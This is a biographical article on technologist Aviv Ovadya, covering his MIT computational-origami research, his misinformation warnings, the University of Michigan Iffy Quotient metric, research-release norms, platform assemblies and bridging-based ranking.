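# Aviv Ovadya: a career from MIT and the technology industry to the AI &amp; Democracy Foundation

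## Computer science at MIT and work as a software engineer, to early 2016

Aviv Ovadya is a technologist and researcher who founded and heads the AI & Democracy Foundation, a California nonprofit that works on democratic ways to make decisions about artificial intelligence. He studied computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he finished a master's degree in 2010, and then worked as a software engineer, mostly in Silicon Valley. According to the BuzzFeed News profile *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018), he gave up that work in early 2016 to try to head off a crisis of online misinformation. By February 2018 he was chief technologist of the Center for Social Media Responsibility at the University of Michigan. He then held research fellowships, including one at Harvard's Belfer Center in 2021–22, and in October 2023 the Journal of Democracy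 published his essay "Reimagining Democracy for AI". KGI, a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, lists him as the foundation's founder and chief executive.

Much of Ovadya's later work involves a few ideas. A *ranking system* is the software that selects and orders the posts each user of a social platform sees. In *representative deliberation*, a group chosen by lot to mirror the public hears evidence and discusses it before making a decision; the best-known form is the citizens' assembly. *AI governance* means the laws, institutions and company rules for controlling how AI is built and used. *AI alignment* is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, which raises the question of whose intentions count. The AI & Democracy Foundation favours representative deliberation for such questions because it believes politicians and companies have structural incentives to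 decide them badly or not at all.

### Origami algorithms at MIT

Ovadya's research at MIT was in computational origami, a branch of computer science concerned with which shapes a flat sheet can fold into and how to calculate the folds. By 2000 researchers had proved that any surface made of flat polygons can be folded from a large enough square of paper, but their method needed a new *crease pattern* (the network of lines along which the sheet folds) for every shape. In *A Universal Crease Pattern for Folding Orthogonal Shapes* (2009), Nadia Benbernou, Erik Demaine, Martin Demaine and Ovadya, all at MIT's computer science laboratory, asked how many shapes a single pattern could produce.

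Their target shapes were *polycubes*, solids built from equal cubes joined face to face. With small enough cubes, polycubes can approximate any solid, much as pixels approximate a picture. The pattern is a grid of squares, each cut vertically, horizontally and along both diagonals into eight right-angled triangles. Origami artists call this style box pleating. The pattern is "universal" because, for each number of cubes, one finite sheet of it can fold into every polycube of that size. A given shape uses only some of the lines. The folder assigns each line an angle between −180 and +180 degrees, which is negative for a valley fold, positive for a mountain fold and zero for a line that stays flat.

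The motivation was *programmable matter*, material that changes its shape on command. The manufacturer of a self-folding sheet has to fix the hinges in advance, and each hinge needs a small motor or other device to bend it. If each shape required different creases, it would also require a separate sheet. With a universal pattern, the manufacturer can make one sheet and use software to select the shape.

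The theorem is that any polycube of n cubes folds from a rectangle of the pattern measuring (4n + 1) by (2n + 1), where one unit is the edge of a cube. Every outer face except one is *seamless*, meaning a single uncreased square of paper covers it.

The proof is by induction on the number of cubes. For a single cube, the formula gives a 5 by 3 sheet, and the paper shows the creases that fold it into the cube. For a polycube of n cubes, the proof assumes that the theorem holds for n − 1. A cube other than the one with the seamed face can be removed without splitting the rest. (If each cube is a point and cubes that share a face are linked, removing links from loops until no loops remain leaves a tree. The tree has at least two points with only one link, and at least one of them is not the cube with the seamed face.) By assumption, the remaining cubes fold from the smaller sheet, and one uncreased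 square of that sheet covers the face where the removed cube sat.

We unfold the smaller sheet, find that square, and insert two columns of paper on each side of it, one row above it and one row below. This adds four columns and two rows to the sheet, as the formula requires, and makes room around the square for the 5 by 3 pattern of a single cube. We fold that cube first. Pleats take up the extra paper, leaving a sheet of the old size with a cube standing where the square was. We then repeat the old folding as though the cube were still a flat square. Nothing obstructs this, because the old folding never creased that square, and the new cube ends up in its proper place.

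For ten cubes, the first cube takes 5 by 3 and the other nine add 36 columns and 18 rows, so the sheet is 41 by 21. A square sheet would need a side of 41 with this method, or 1,681 unit squares. Benbernou and her co-authors reduced this by turning the construction 90 degrees at every other step, so that the sheet grows by an average of three rows and three columns per step. For n cubes, the side of the square is then 3n + 2, so ten cubes need a side of 32, or 1,024 unit squares. The spare paper at the edge folds over to hide the seams on the last face.

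Ten cubes joined face to face have at most 42 outer faces, so about 96 percent of the square still ends up hidden inside or stacked underneath. Some of this waste is unavoidable with a square sheet, because a row of n cubes is n units long and folding can never move two points of a sheet further apart. The side of the square therefore has to grow in proportion to n with any method.

In 2010 Benbernou, Demaine and colleagues published a revised version in the proceedings of an origami conference in Singapore, with Ovadya as corresponding author. *Universal Hinge Patterns for Folding Orthogonal Shapes* treats the fold for a single cube as an interchangeable "cube gadget" and offers two alternatives to the box-pleated one, the first using regular slits in the paper and the second using extra hinges at an angle of about 27 degrees. Either adds only two rows and two columns per cube, so ten cubes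 fold from a sheet of 21 by 22, less than half the area of the 32-unit square. The earliest design of the 27-degree gadget that the four knew of was David Huffman's, from 1978. Ovadya came up with it independently in middle school, around 2000, according to a footnote.

The revised paper also describes a more serious problem than wasted area. In an L-shaped polycube with two long arms, the pleats from one arm cross the pleats from the other beneath a single face, and the number of layers there grows with the square of the number of cubes. The theorem still holds because mathematical paper has no thickness, but a sheet full of electronics would not fold.

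Erik Demaine supervised Ovadya's 61-page Master of Engineering thesis, *Origami transformers* (2010), which moved from whether a folding exists to how to carry it out. Ovadya showed how to calculate an unambiguous sequence of folding steps for N cubes in O(N²) time, so doubling the number of cubes increases the computing time at most roughly fourfold. He also extended the method to larger classes of shapes with better use of paper, and demonstrated a program that automates part of the folding.

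The implementation described in the conference paper appears to be only partial. The user builds a polycube on screen by pushing out one cube after another. The program, written in Ruby, displays the folds for each step and saves a drawing, which a cutting plotter then scores onto a sheet. A person folds the sheet one cube at a time until no scored lines are left. The program does not work out the final folded state, and it omits some of the slanting creases that later steps create.

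### What became of the theorem

*Programmable matter by folding* (Hawkes, An and colleagues, 2010) cited the 2009 theorem as part of the theoretical basis for a self-folding sheet built at Harvard and MIT. Benbernou and Erik Demaine were on the team that built it, but Ovadya was not. The sheet had 32 triangular tiles and was less than half a millimetre thick. An electric current heated twenty strips of metal foil, which bent back into a preset folded shape, and small magnets held the finished folds shut. On command, the sheet folded itself into a boat and then, after someone had flattened it by hand, into a paper airplane.

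The team explained why there were only two shapes, far fewer than the theorem allows. The general algorithm requires a very fine grid, and human origami designers often found foldings that worked with a coarser one. The mathematics also assumes a sheet that has no thickness and can flex as it moves, but the real tiles were stiff. Ovadya and his co-authors had left open which polycubes a sheet of rigid panels could fold into.

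Six years later, Benbernou, Demaine and colleagues (2016) returned to the problem without Ovadya in *Universal Hinge Patterns for Folding Strips Efficiently into Any Grid Polyhedron*. They replaced the square sheet with a long strip, one unit wide, that winds over the surface of a shape. For any polycube whose surface has no holes through it, the strip needs only twice the area of that surface and never lies more than two layers deep. A straight row of ten cubes, which has 42 faces, would take a strip 84 units long instead of a square of 1,024 units. If the shape has no very fine features, the strip also folds with rigid panels and without colliding with itself.

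Strips therefore look like the better plan for robotics. The earlier work's lasting contribution was the idea of a universal pattern, and the 2016 paper still presents the box-pleated result as the main one of its kind. Demaine (2012) spent half a lecture on it in the MIT course *Geometric Folding Algorithms*, and the slides on MIT OpenCourseWare credit both the joint paper and Ovadya's own 2010 work.

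### Google, Quora and start-ups

Ovadya's career is least documented between his thesis and early 2016. Almost all the public information about this period comes from a line or two in short biographies on the websites of institutions that later hosted him or his talks. These biographies list employers but no dates and hardly any job titles.

Ovadya wrote software for companies including Google and Quora, a question-and-answer website, and consulted for early-stage start-ups as an engineer and product designer, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, where he later held a fellowship. The World Science Festival names the same two companies and "many startups", and mentions product design and research as well as software engineering. The Belfer Center adds that he spent short periods in Vietnam and Brazil, but names no employer in either country. The Conversation,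 a news site for academic authors, says he worked in industry "in San Francisco and internationally", and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia describes the whole period only as "a stint in industry".

It is unclear how long he spent at each place, or in what order. The festival's biography lists Google, then the MIT laboratory, then Quora. If that order is chronological, he worked at Google before or during his MIT years and may have been an intern, but a list in a speaker's biography is weak evidence. Warzel calls the work at Quora and similar companies "engineering stints", which suggests the jobs were short.

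Ovadya later criticised the ranking systems of large platforms and proposed replacements for them. Google ranks search results and Quora ranks answers, so either job could have given him first-hand experience of building such systems. But no available account places him on a team that did this work, so the jobs can't be cited as a credential for his later arguments about ranking.

Even the end of this period is slightly unclear. Warzel writes that Ovadya dropped everything in "early 2016", but opens the same profile by saying that a realisation in mid-2016 made him abandon his work. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya counts himself among the few people raising the alarm in mid-2016. Both accounts would fit if he left his job early in the year and spoke up some months later.

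The notes often list an emoji proposal alongside the engineering work. Ovadya and Ashwini Oruganti (2016) submitted *Broccoli Emoji Submission* on October 30 of that year, after Ovadya had left the industry. The eight-page proposal asked the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard set of text characters, to add a broccoli emoji. It has headings such as frequency of use, distinctiveness and completeness. On Google Trends, "broccoli" outranked "eggplant" and "sweet potato", two vegetables that already had emoji. The pair argued that people would also use the symbol for healthy eating, for food that is healthier than it is tasty, and for marijuana, a meaning that a recent hip-hop song had spread. They said the green stem and the tilt would distinguish it from a tree. The consortium approved broccoli in 2017 as part of Unicode 10.0, according to Emojipedia, an online reference work on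 emoji.

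## Warnings about misinformation and the University of Michigan post, 2016 to 2018

### The "Infocalypse" talk

Ovadya gave up engineering in 2016 because he thought the large platforms had no real defence against anyone who used them to spread false information. A few weeks before the US presidential election that November, he presented this view to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area in a talk titled "Infocalypse". In a 2020 interview with BuzzFeed News, he defined the word as the point at which misinformation reaches a critical threshold and a society can no longer function.

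In the talk, Ovadya mainly argued that Facebook, Twitter and Google put clicks, shares and advertising money ahead of the quality of information. Misleading or polarising material often attracts more clicks and shares than accurate material, so the platforms reward the people who produce it, even if nobody at the companies wants that result. A foreign government or a fraudster can exploit this weakness deliberately, and Ovadya saw nothing in place to stop them.

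According to Warzel, employees of the big platforms largely ignored the presentation, including a few from Facebook who later led the company's effort to clean up its News Feed. Ovadya compared the situation to a car careening out of control whose passengers "didn't even see the car". This account dates from sixteen months after the talk and seems to rest mostly on Ovadya's recollection.

### Work with journalists and fact-checkers

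In 2016 Ovadya used an off-the-shelf analytics tool to check the most popular news on online platforms and found that a significant proportion was inaccurate or misleading. Late that year he began building a dashboard to track how much attention unreliable sources received. A 2017 Knight News Innovation Fellowship at Columbia's Tow Center paid for part of the work.

He also consulted for the fact-checking website Snopes on what the Tow Center calls a "misinformation triage engine", presumably software to help fact-checkers decide which claims to check first. He helped start the Credibility Indicators Working Group, which won a Knight Prototype Grant for work on increasing the flow of accurate news. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a policy group that later published his work, lists him as a founding member of the Credibility Coalition. The coalition is a network of researchers and journalists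 that develops shared ways to judge whether online content is credible.

### The BuzzFeed News profile

Warzel's profile of February 12, 2018 made Ovadya widely known. The headline credited him with predicting the "2016 fake news crisis", but most of the article was about what he expected next. AI was making it cheap to produce *synthetic media* (images, sound, video or text made or altered by software). Researchers had already made videos in which world leaders appeared to say things they had never said, and anonymous programmers were putting celebrities' faces into pornography. Ovadya described four main harms that could follow.

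*Diplomacy manipulation* means using a fake to make a government believe that something has happened. Someone could train software on hundreds of hours of footage of Donald Trump or Kim Jong Un, for example, and produce a clip of the leader declaring nuclear war. Even a clip that experts could expose as fake could provoke a reckless retaliation if it convinced an enemy for long enough.

*Polity simulation* is the faking of public opinion. Political campaigns have long paid for imitation grassroots movements, but people had to write the letters and make the calls. Ovadya expected AI-driven bots to take over this work, filling senators' inboxes and jamming congressional switchboards with seemingly heartfelt pleas. Legislators would be unable to tell the bots from real voters, who would have to compete with them for legislators' attention.

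Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. In *automated laser phishing*, software would scan a target's social media, work out who the target trusts, and write a believable message that appears to come from that person. Skilled fraudsters could already do this by hand to a few victims. Ovadya thought the real change would come when software let anyone do it to everyone.

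Ovadya feared that such fakes, if they became common, would lead to *reality apathy*. People would start to ignore their inboxes if every piece of spam looked like a message from a friend. They would stop following the news if they could not tell real from false, and voters would no longer know enough for democracy to work. He said this apathy was already common in places where people assume that information is bad.

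Ovadya also mentioned "human puppets", a future black market in people who can be manipulated, but called such long-range scenarios far-fetched. Renée DiResta, another researcher interviewed for the profile, pointed out that synthetic media can do harm even when no one makes a fake, because a politician caught on tape can say that the recording might be fake.

Ovadya's own article of spring 2018 described fewer scenarios and proposed four remedies. He wanted continuous monitoring of the information people receive, which he was working on at the time. He wanted boards to review the social effects of AI research and new platform features, much as ethics boards review medical studies. He also proposed technical infrastructure to prove when and where a video was captured. He warned that labelling a forgery was unlikely to be enough, because the label also has to change what people believe. Finally,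 he wanted platforms to stop rewarding sensational and divisive material with attention and money.

### How much foresight, and how much alarm

The headline is overstated, because the crisis Ovadya described had already begun. *Iffy Quotient* (Resnick, Ovadya and Gilchrist, 2018) later found that links from unreliable sites had been becoming more prominent on Facebook and Twitter since April 2016, six months before the talk. The journalist Craig Silverman had also described the problem earlier, in a 2015 report on online misinformation published with the Tow Center. Ovadya does seem to have recognized it well before the platforms did. After the election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still called it "crazy" to think that fake news on the site had played a crucial role.

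Much of the vocabulary and some of the threats also predated the profile. Beebom, a technology site, noted in 2018 that internet users had long joked about the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse", meaning drug dealers, money launderers, paedophiles and terrorists. Ovadya said that security researchers were already discussing laser phishing. A crude form of polity simulation had taken place the previous summer, when more than a million fake accounts flooded a US regulator's public consultation on internet rules.

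Silverman doubted that deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people) would change much. He told the Global Investigative Journalism Network that a deepfake aimed at an already polarised group works much like a false article, because the group's members accept whatever fits their views. He thought the more immediate problem might be the time newsrooms spend working out whether a video is real.

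Ovadya argued that alarm is useful while there is still time to act, telling Warzel that "alarmism can be good". He said he came from the open-source software culture and did not want to stop the technology, only to make people examine its consequences. He also saw signs that warnings worked, since few people had listened at first but some checks and balances were beginning to appear by early 2018. This is a reasonable defence of warning about things that may never happen, but it makes the warnings hard to test, because a disaster that does not happen can be counted as evidence that they worked.

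The coronavirus pandemic was the first serious test of Ovadya's warnings. In May 2020 *Plandemic*, a 26-minute film of false claims about the virus, drew more than 8 million views within days. BuzzFeed News declared that the information apocalypse had arrived, caused by a frightened and divided public rather than advanced technology. Ovadya stood by his 2018 prediction and raised the threat level "at least a notch, if not two" on a scale of ten, but agreed that deepfakes had not been necessary. The episode supports his 2016 argument about platform incentives better than his 2018 emphasis on synthetic media.

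Of the threats Ovadya described, laser phishing had come closest to his description by 2025. In May of that year, the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. In July, the State Department warned that someone had used AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers. This was also an attempt at diplomacy manipulation. However, no known fake has provoked military retaliation, and people still use their inboxes.

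Polity simulation is harder to judge, because a successful campaign would look like ordinary public opinion. The evidence on reality apathy is mixed. Only 31 percent of Americans say they trust the media, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Do You Report the News in a Post-Truth World?* (2025), but many are moving their trust to influencers and podcasts rather than giving up on information. NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, measured a 17 percent rise in engagement with news on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and a fall on every other platform it covered. American society is still functioning, so the infocalypse, by Ovadya's definition, has not happened.

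### Chief technologist at Michigan

Ovadya was the founding chief technologist of the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility in 2017 and 2018. The university's School of Information, which houses the centre, announced it in March 2018, and the provost's office provided funding. The centre's director, Paul Resnick, is a computer scientist who also uses social science methods.

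Resnick said in an interview with Nicholson (2019), in *University of Michigan Q&A*, that he had met Ovadya about eighteen months earlier, which would be around the summer of 2017. Resnick already had in mind a chart that Silverman had published just after the 2016 election. It compared the twenty most popular stories from fake news sites with the twenty most popular from other sites, and showed that the fake ones had gained ground. Silverman had made the comparison only once, but Ovadya had built a prototype that used NewsWhip's data to make a similar one continuously. Resnick brought him in to turn the prototype into a permanent public service. Ovadya designed the system, and Vitaliy Lyapota wrote most of the software. By the time the centre launched it as the Iffy Quotient in October 2018, Ovadya had left the post and was a consultant to the centre.

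The Iffy Quotient was the first of the centre's *platform health metrics*, which outsiders use to track how well a platform meets a public responsibility. Technology companies already track page views and advertising revenue, and they reward managers who improve them. An outside measure can draw attention to a problem that a company does not track or would rather not publish. It can also make a company's progress believable, because the public has little reason to trust a figure that the company defines, calculates and chooses to release. Resnick and colleagues saw the alternative as accountability by "gotcha" anecdotes. Anecdotes cannot show that a platform is improving, because a platform with billions of posts will always have some terrible ones.

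They also acknowledged that a company might improve the number without improving what the number is meant to measure. Resnick had consulted for Facebook, one of the two companies measured, though the paper describes the work as independent.

### How the Iffy Quotient works

The calculation starts with NewsWhip, which follows new pages on more than 400,000 websites. For Facebook it counts reactions such as likes, as well as shares and comments. For Twitter it counts tweets and retweets of links posted by a set of at least 300,000 accounts. Each day the centre took the 5,000 links with the most engagement on each platform.

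The centre then sorted the links by the site they came from. In 2018 it used Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website that rates news sources. Sites on its "questionable" or "conspiracy" lists counted as iffy, sites on any other list counted as OK, and unlisted sites counted as unknown. Breitbart and Occupy Democrats were iffy, for example, while Fox News and Vox were OK. From 2019 the centre relied first on NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score sites on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors. A site that scored below 60 counted as iffy unless it was satire. The centre used Media Bias/Fact Check only for sites that NewsGuard had not rated.

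The last step was to divide the iffy part by a total, and the centre changed this formula twice. Suppose that on one day 250 of the 5,000 links come from iffy sites, 2,250 from OK sites and 2,500 from unknown ones. Suppose also that users engage 2 million times with the iffy links and 8 million times with the OK links. These invented figures give three different results:

| Version | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
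|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Iffy links as a share of all links | 250 ÷ 5,000 | 5% |
| 2019 | Iffy links as a share of rated links | 250 ÷ 2,500 | 10% |
| 2023 | Iffy sites' share of engagement with rated links | 2 million ÷ 10 million | 20% |

The 2018 formula in effect treated every unknown site as OK, which lowered the figure because 40 to 60 percent of links were unknown on most dates. The 2019 formula leaves unknown sites out, which is like assuming they are iffy as often as the rated ones. The 2023 formula gives more weight to links that more people engage with. It probably comes closest to measuring what matters, the share of people's attention that goes to unreliable sites, but it depends more on the accuracy of NewsWhip's counts.

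For August 2018, the original method put Facebook at about 4 percent, and the 2019 method put it at about 12 percent. Leaving out the unknown links would raise the 4 percent to between 7 and 10 percent, so the switch to NewsGuard's ratings probably accounts for most of the remaining increase.

### The trend from 2016 to 2019, and the end of the data

Under the 2019 method, the figures for Facebook and Twitter rose from April 2016 and peaked around election day in November. Facebook's began to fall in about March 2017. It dropped from 12.2 percent on October 1, 2018 to 7.2 percent on July 1, 2019, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *U-M's Iffy Quotient shows steady drop of questionable information on social media* (2019). By then it was well below its early 2016 level. Twitter's figure fell only from 11.1 to 10.9 percent over the same nine months and stayed considerably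 above its early 2016 level.

The 2019 version of the white paper does not identify a cause. Interest in sensational political news may have faded after the election, and publishers may have produced less of it. Facebook also began showing stories lower in the feed when fact-checkers had labelled them false. Changes in public interest should have affected both Facebook and Twitter, so the steeper fall on Facebook suggests that its policies helped. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found a similar pattern in a separate study of 570 sites known for false stories. Engagement with these sites on Facebook fell by nearly two-thirds between the end of 2016 and July 2018, while tweets of their links increased slightly.

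Resnick and his co-authors warned against reading much into the absolute numbers. Unreliable sites also publish accurate stories, and the measure counts those as iffy too. NewsWhip may miss short-lived sites, and fake accounts can push a link into the top 5,000. Many popular links have nothing to do with news, and a number of the unknown ones were about Korean pop music. The centre wanted to filter these out but could not build a reliable enough classifier. The authors argued that such errors stay fairly stable, so comparisons over time and between platforms are still meaningful.

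The comparison over time holds up well, because the rise before the election and Facebook's later decline appear in both the 2018 and the 2019 versions. The comparison between platforms is weaker, because the choice of ratings and formula can decide which platform looks worse when their scores are close. The original method gave Facebook 3.6 percent and Twitter 4.4 percent in mid-October 2018, according to Campus Technology's *U-M Tracker Measures Reliability of News on Facebook, Twitter* (2018). The 2019 method put Facebook about one point above Twitter at the start of that month.

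The improvement on Facebook did not last. In the 2023 version of their paper, Resnick and colleagues used an engagement-based method and reported that Facebook's figure fell to 4.6 percent in August 2019 but passed 20 percent in the summer of 2021. Twitter's figure was nearly 30 percent in November 2020, 5.4 percent in March 2022 and 22.6 percent in January 2023.

Resnick said at the launch that the Center for Social Media Responsibility could hold platforms to account "by publishing continuously". The Iffy Quotient data stop in July 2025, and the centre's *Projects* page lists the measure as "No longer updating", without a reason. Two of the centre's other measures, one of toxic comments and one of user-written fact-checks on X (formerly Twitter), stopped in March and May 2026.

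## The Thoughtful Technology Project and the research fellowships, 2018 to 2023

After Michigan, Ovadya worked mainly through the Thoughtful Technology Project, a San Francisco nonprofit that he founded and that later became the AI & Democracy Foundation. Its start date is uncertain. An undated author's note in the Columbia Journalism Review describes it as "launching soon", and the earliest dated work under its name appears to be a July 2019 research paper. Ovadya's co-authors in these years worked elsewhere and his biographies mention no staff, so the project seems to have been mostly a name for his own research and consulting.

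He also held several fellowships and looser affiliations, some of them at the same time.

| Organisation | Role | Known dates |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Securing Democracy, German Marshall Fund | Non-resident fellow | By 2020, until at least 2021 |
| Belfer Center, Harvard | Fellow, Technology and Public Purpose Project | 2021–22 |
| Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | Affiliate | By January 2023, until at least July 2023 |
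| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Affiliate | By January 2023 |
| newDemocracy Foundation | Research fellow | Undated, probably 2023 |
| Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Visiting researcher | Undated, probably 2023 |

The first date comes from a speaker biography published by MIT Technology Review, and a note at Tech Policy Press shows that the alliance fellowship overlapped with the Belfer year. Only the Belfer fellowship has a clear start and end. A non-resident fellow does not work at the host institution, and an affiliate usually has a weaker connection and no job there. It is unclear which of these positions paid him.

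Ovadya consulted throughout the period. According to the Belfer Center, his clients besides Snopes included the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, and Meedan, which builds software for fact-checkers. The Conversation also lists the Civic Health Project, which tries to reduce partisan hostility in the United States, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

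### Release practices for synthetic media research

In 2018 Ovadya had called for boards to review the social effects of AI research. A year later he and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, took up the narrower problem of how scientists should publish a technique that other people could misuse. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) used voice cloning as its main example. Software that imitates a person's voice is useful for translation and audio editing, and also for fraud.

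They distinguished three hazards. A *product hazard* is a finished tool that anyone can run. A *data hazard* is material, such as code or a trained model, that helps people with some technical skill. An *attention hazard* is the idea itself, which may not have occurred to a criminal before. The remedies can conflict. A researcher who keeps quiet about voice-cloning scams avoids giving criminals the idea, but telephone companies then have less reason to stop callers from faking their numbers.

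Timing matters because once a technology has become easy to get, it is generally impossible to make it hard to get again. The pair called this the *access ratchet*. Researchers had been able to generate realistic faces for more than a year before websites let anyone do it instantly. People who ran fake accounts then no longer needed photographs of real people, which a reverse image search can trace.

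Ovadya and Whittlestone divided the decision to publish risky research, which debates tended to treat as a yes-or-no question, into what to release, when, and to whom. Researchers can release a working program, the source code, the training data, the trained model or only a paper. They can do so at once, after a fixed delay, in increasingly powerful versions, or after an event such as another team's replication. They can give access to everyone, to applicants they approve one by one, or to people who have passed an audit. A voice-cloning team could, for example, publish its paper immediately, share the model with researchers who build detectors, and reconsider a public release every two months.

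Several of these options came from other fields. Computer security researchers delay disclosing a flaw until someone can fix it, and biology laboratories match their precautions to the danger of the microbe.

All restrictions have drawbacks. Open publication lets other scientists check and extend a result, and it spreads the benefits. If a few groups keep the best systems to themselves, they gain power over how the technology develops. Secrecy can also make an advance look more threatening than it is. Restrictions may fail, too, because two harmless papers can be combined into something dangerous, and a laboratory that ignores the restrictions gains an advantage over its competitors. Ovadya and Whittlestone did not recommend a single policy, but they wanted funding for institutions that could assess risks and vet applicants, a job that individual researchers were doing with improvised web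 searches.

Later events supported the sceptics. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, described how Google withheld the code for a technique that copies a visual style, and one person reproduced it within eleven days. Meta limited its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone leaked it a week later. Delays that short leave almost no time to build defences, and gaining that time was one of the main reasons for delaying.

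### Platform democracy

Deciding who may use a dangerous model is one case of a problem Ovadya had been thinking about since at least 2020. That year he began privately circulating a two-page proposal for governing social platforms. The Belfer Center published the full version as a working paper, *Towards Platform Democracy*, which the blog Equality by Lot (2022) dates to October 18, 2021. The paper concerns disputes such as which political advertisements Facebook should accept, or how a platform should weigh privacy against safety.

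Company heads now make most of these decisions. The public can't vote them out, and they often gain nothing by serving the public. Many don't want the responsibility, since any rule on political advertising will anger some party that may retaliate. Governments are also poorly placed to make these decisions. Rules about speech affect politicians' chances of re-election, and authoritarian rulers would use them to entrench their power. Even a well-meaning democratic government may run into gridlock or constitutional limits on regulating speech.

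Ovadya rejected two simpler alternatives. Facebook had once let users vote on its policies, but hardly anyone took part. Personal settings, such as a switch for less sensational content, don't solve the problem either, because few people change them and those who do still live in a society affected by what everyone else sees.

He proposed a *platform assembly*, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that had helped Ireland deal with abortion and France with climate policy. For political advertising on Facebook in the United States, it would work as follows:

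1. Zuckerberg gives a fixed sum to an impartial organiser, with a defined question, and states in advance what Facebook will do with the answer.
2. The organiser invites users to enter a lottery and draws about 100 of them to match the population. People who don't use Facebook but feel the effects of its decisions could enter too.
3. The members, who are paid, spend one to three weekends learning about the issue. Politicians, campaigners, academics and Facebook's own staff present their cases in public hearings.
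4. The members discuss the question in small groups with trained facilitators, for at least one more weekend. They write and amend proposals and then vote on each.
5. Facebook carries out its commitment.

The whole process could take less than three months. Ovadya expected most readers to doubt that people chosen by lottery could do this well, and cited research in which ordinary citizens, given time and good facilitation, deliberated competently and became less polarised. The Irish and French assemblies are less reassuring as precedents for whether Facebook would act on the result. Elected governments convened them, and voters could punish a government that ignored their conclusions, but Facebook's users have no such power over Zuckerberg.

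Ovadya's answer to this objection is the commitment in the first step, and he offered two versions of it. Facebook could promise to adopt every proposal that wins, say, more than 70 percent of the vote, or it could promise a detailed explanation whenever it rejects a proposal with more than 50 percent. The first version would take the decision away from the company, while the second lets the company decide and relies on embarrassment, although the public hearings should make a bad excuse easier to recognise. Neither version helps if a company refuses to commit, and in both the company chooses the question. Ovadya suggested that the questions could instead be chosen by an independent body like Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of experts that reviews the company's content decisions.

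### Meta's community forums

Meta, Facebook's parent company, soon tried something similar. In *Towards Platform Democracy*, a June talk with the same title as the paper, Ovadya (2022) said he had been working with large platforms to start pilots. Meta ran its first pilots on his advice, according to Marketplace's March 2023 radio interview *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*. Twitter had also agreed to a trial but then laid off nearly everyone he was working with.

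In the pilots, about 250 Facebook users in five countries met online over two weekends between February and April 2022. They considered what Facebook should do about climate posts that are misleading but not necessarily false. The Behavioural Insights Team, the consultancy that ran the sessions, found that some participants struggled to distinguish misleading posts from false ones. The users formed three groups, and each voted on a list of options that Facebook supplied. In September 2022, Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* reported that all three groups had reached a similar conclusion, but that Meta would not disclose it.

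Meta then expanded the programme and named it Community Forums. Meta lists five, counting the pilots as the first:

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Climate misinformation | 5 | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | Principles for generative AI | 4 | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | How AI agents and users should interact | 5 | 887 |
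| November 2025 | Uses of AI agents (with other companies) | 2 | 503 |

The later forums use Deliberative Polling, a method from Stanford University. Participants read background material, talk in small groups, question experts, and answer a survey before and after. They respond to options the organisers have prepared, whereas the members of Ovadya's assembly would develop their own.

The forums also commit Meta to less. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, Harris (2022) announced the metaverse forum for Meta and called its recommendations "non-binding". Meta promised to publish the results and explain any action it took, but not to explain why it turned down each popular proposal. Meta says the forum played a direct role in one new feature, mute assist, which detects speech automatically in its public virtual worlds. That is a small result for an exercise with 6,488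 people, and the only evidence for it is Meta's own account.

Ovadya wrote about the metaverse forum for WIRED in July 2023, calling it "ambitious" but putting the word "democratic" in quotation marks. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (2023) reproduces the passage. The forums show that a company can organise deliberation across many countries, but not that it will accept an answer it dislikes, which was the harder part of the proposal.

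### Bridging-based ranking

Ovadya wanted the public to decide, among other questions, whether ranking systems should help to bridge social divides. The method he had in mind, *bridging-based ranking*, favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with one another, instead of rewarding clicks and shares, a practice he had criticised in his 2016 talk.

Suppose a platform has two groups of equal size that seldom agree. Post A appeals to 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, while Post B appeals to 55 percent of each. A system that ranks posts by average approval puts A first, with 60 percent to B's 55 percent. A simple bridging system could instead rank each post by its lower approval figure from the two groups, which would put B first, with 55 percent to A's 30 percent.

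A platform can combine the two rules in a weighted score, giving weight *w* to the lower figure and the rest to the average. Post A then scores 60 − 30*w* and post B always scores 55, so B ranks higher once *w* exceeds one-sixth. The average also depends on the size of the groups. If the first group made up 80 percent of users, A's average would rise to 78 percent, but its lower figure would still be 30.

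In *Bridging Systems* (2023), Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, developed this idea into a research programme. They defined bridging as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides", which does not require people to agree or to stop arguing. They also extended the concept beyond social media to any process that directs people's attention, including a human facilitator's choice of who speaks next.

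A system that applies the idea first needs a model of who tends to disagree with whom. Polis, an online consultation tool that has informed digital policy in Taiwan, builds one from votes. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's short statements. The software places people with similar votes close together, sorts them into two to five groups, and highlights the statements that have support in every group.

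The system then needs a sign that a post will bridge the divide, such as approval from both sides, as in the example. A platform could also periodically ask users how warmly they feel towards each political party, from 0 to 100, and check which posts came before an improvement. Another option is software that detects contemptuous language. Ovadya and Thorburn warned against simply showing people more posts from the other side, because some research suggests this makes relations worse.

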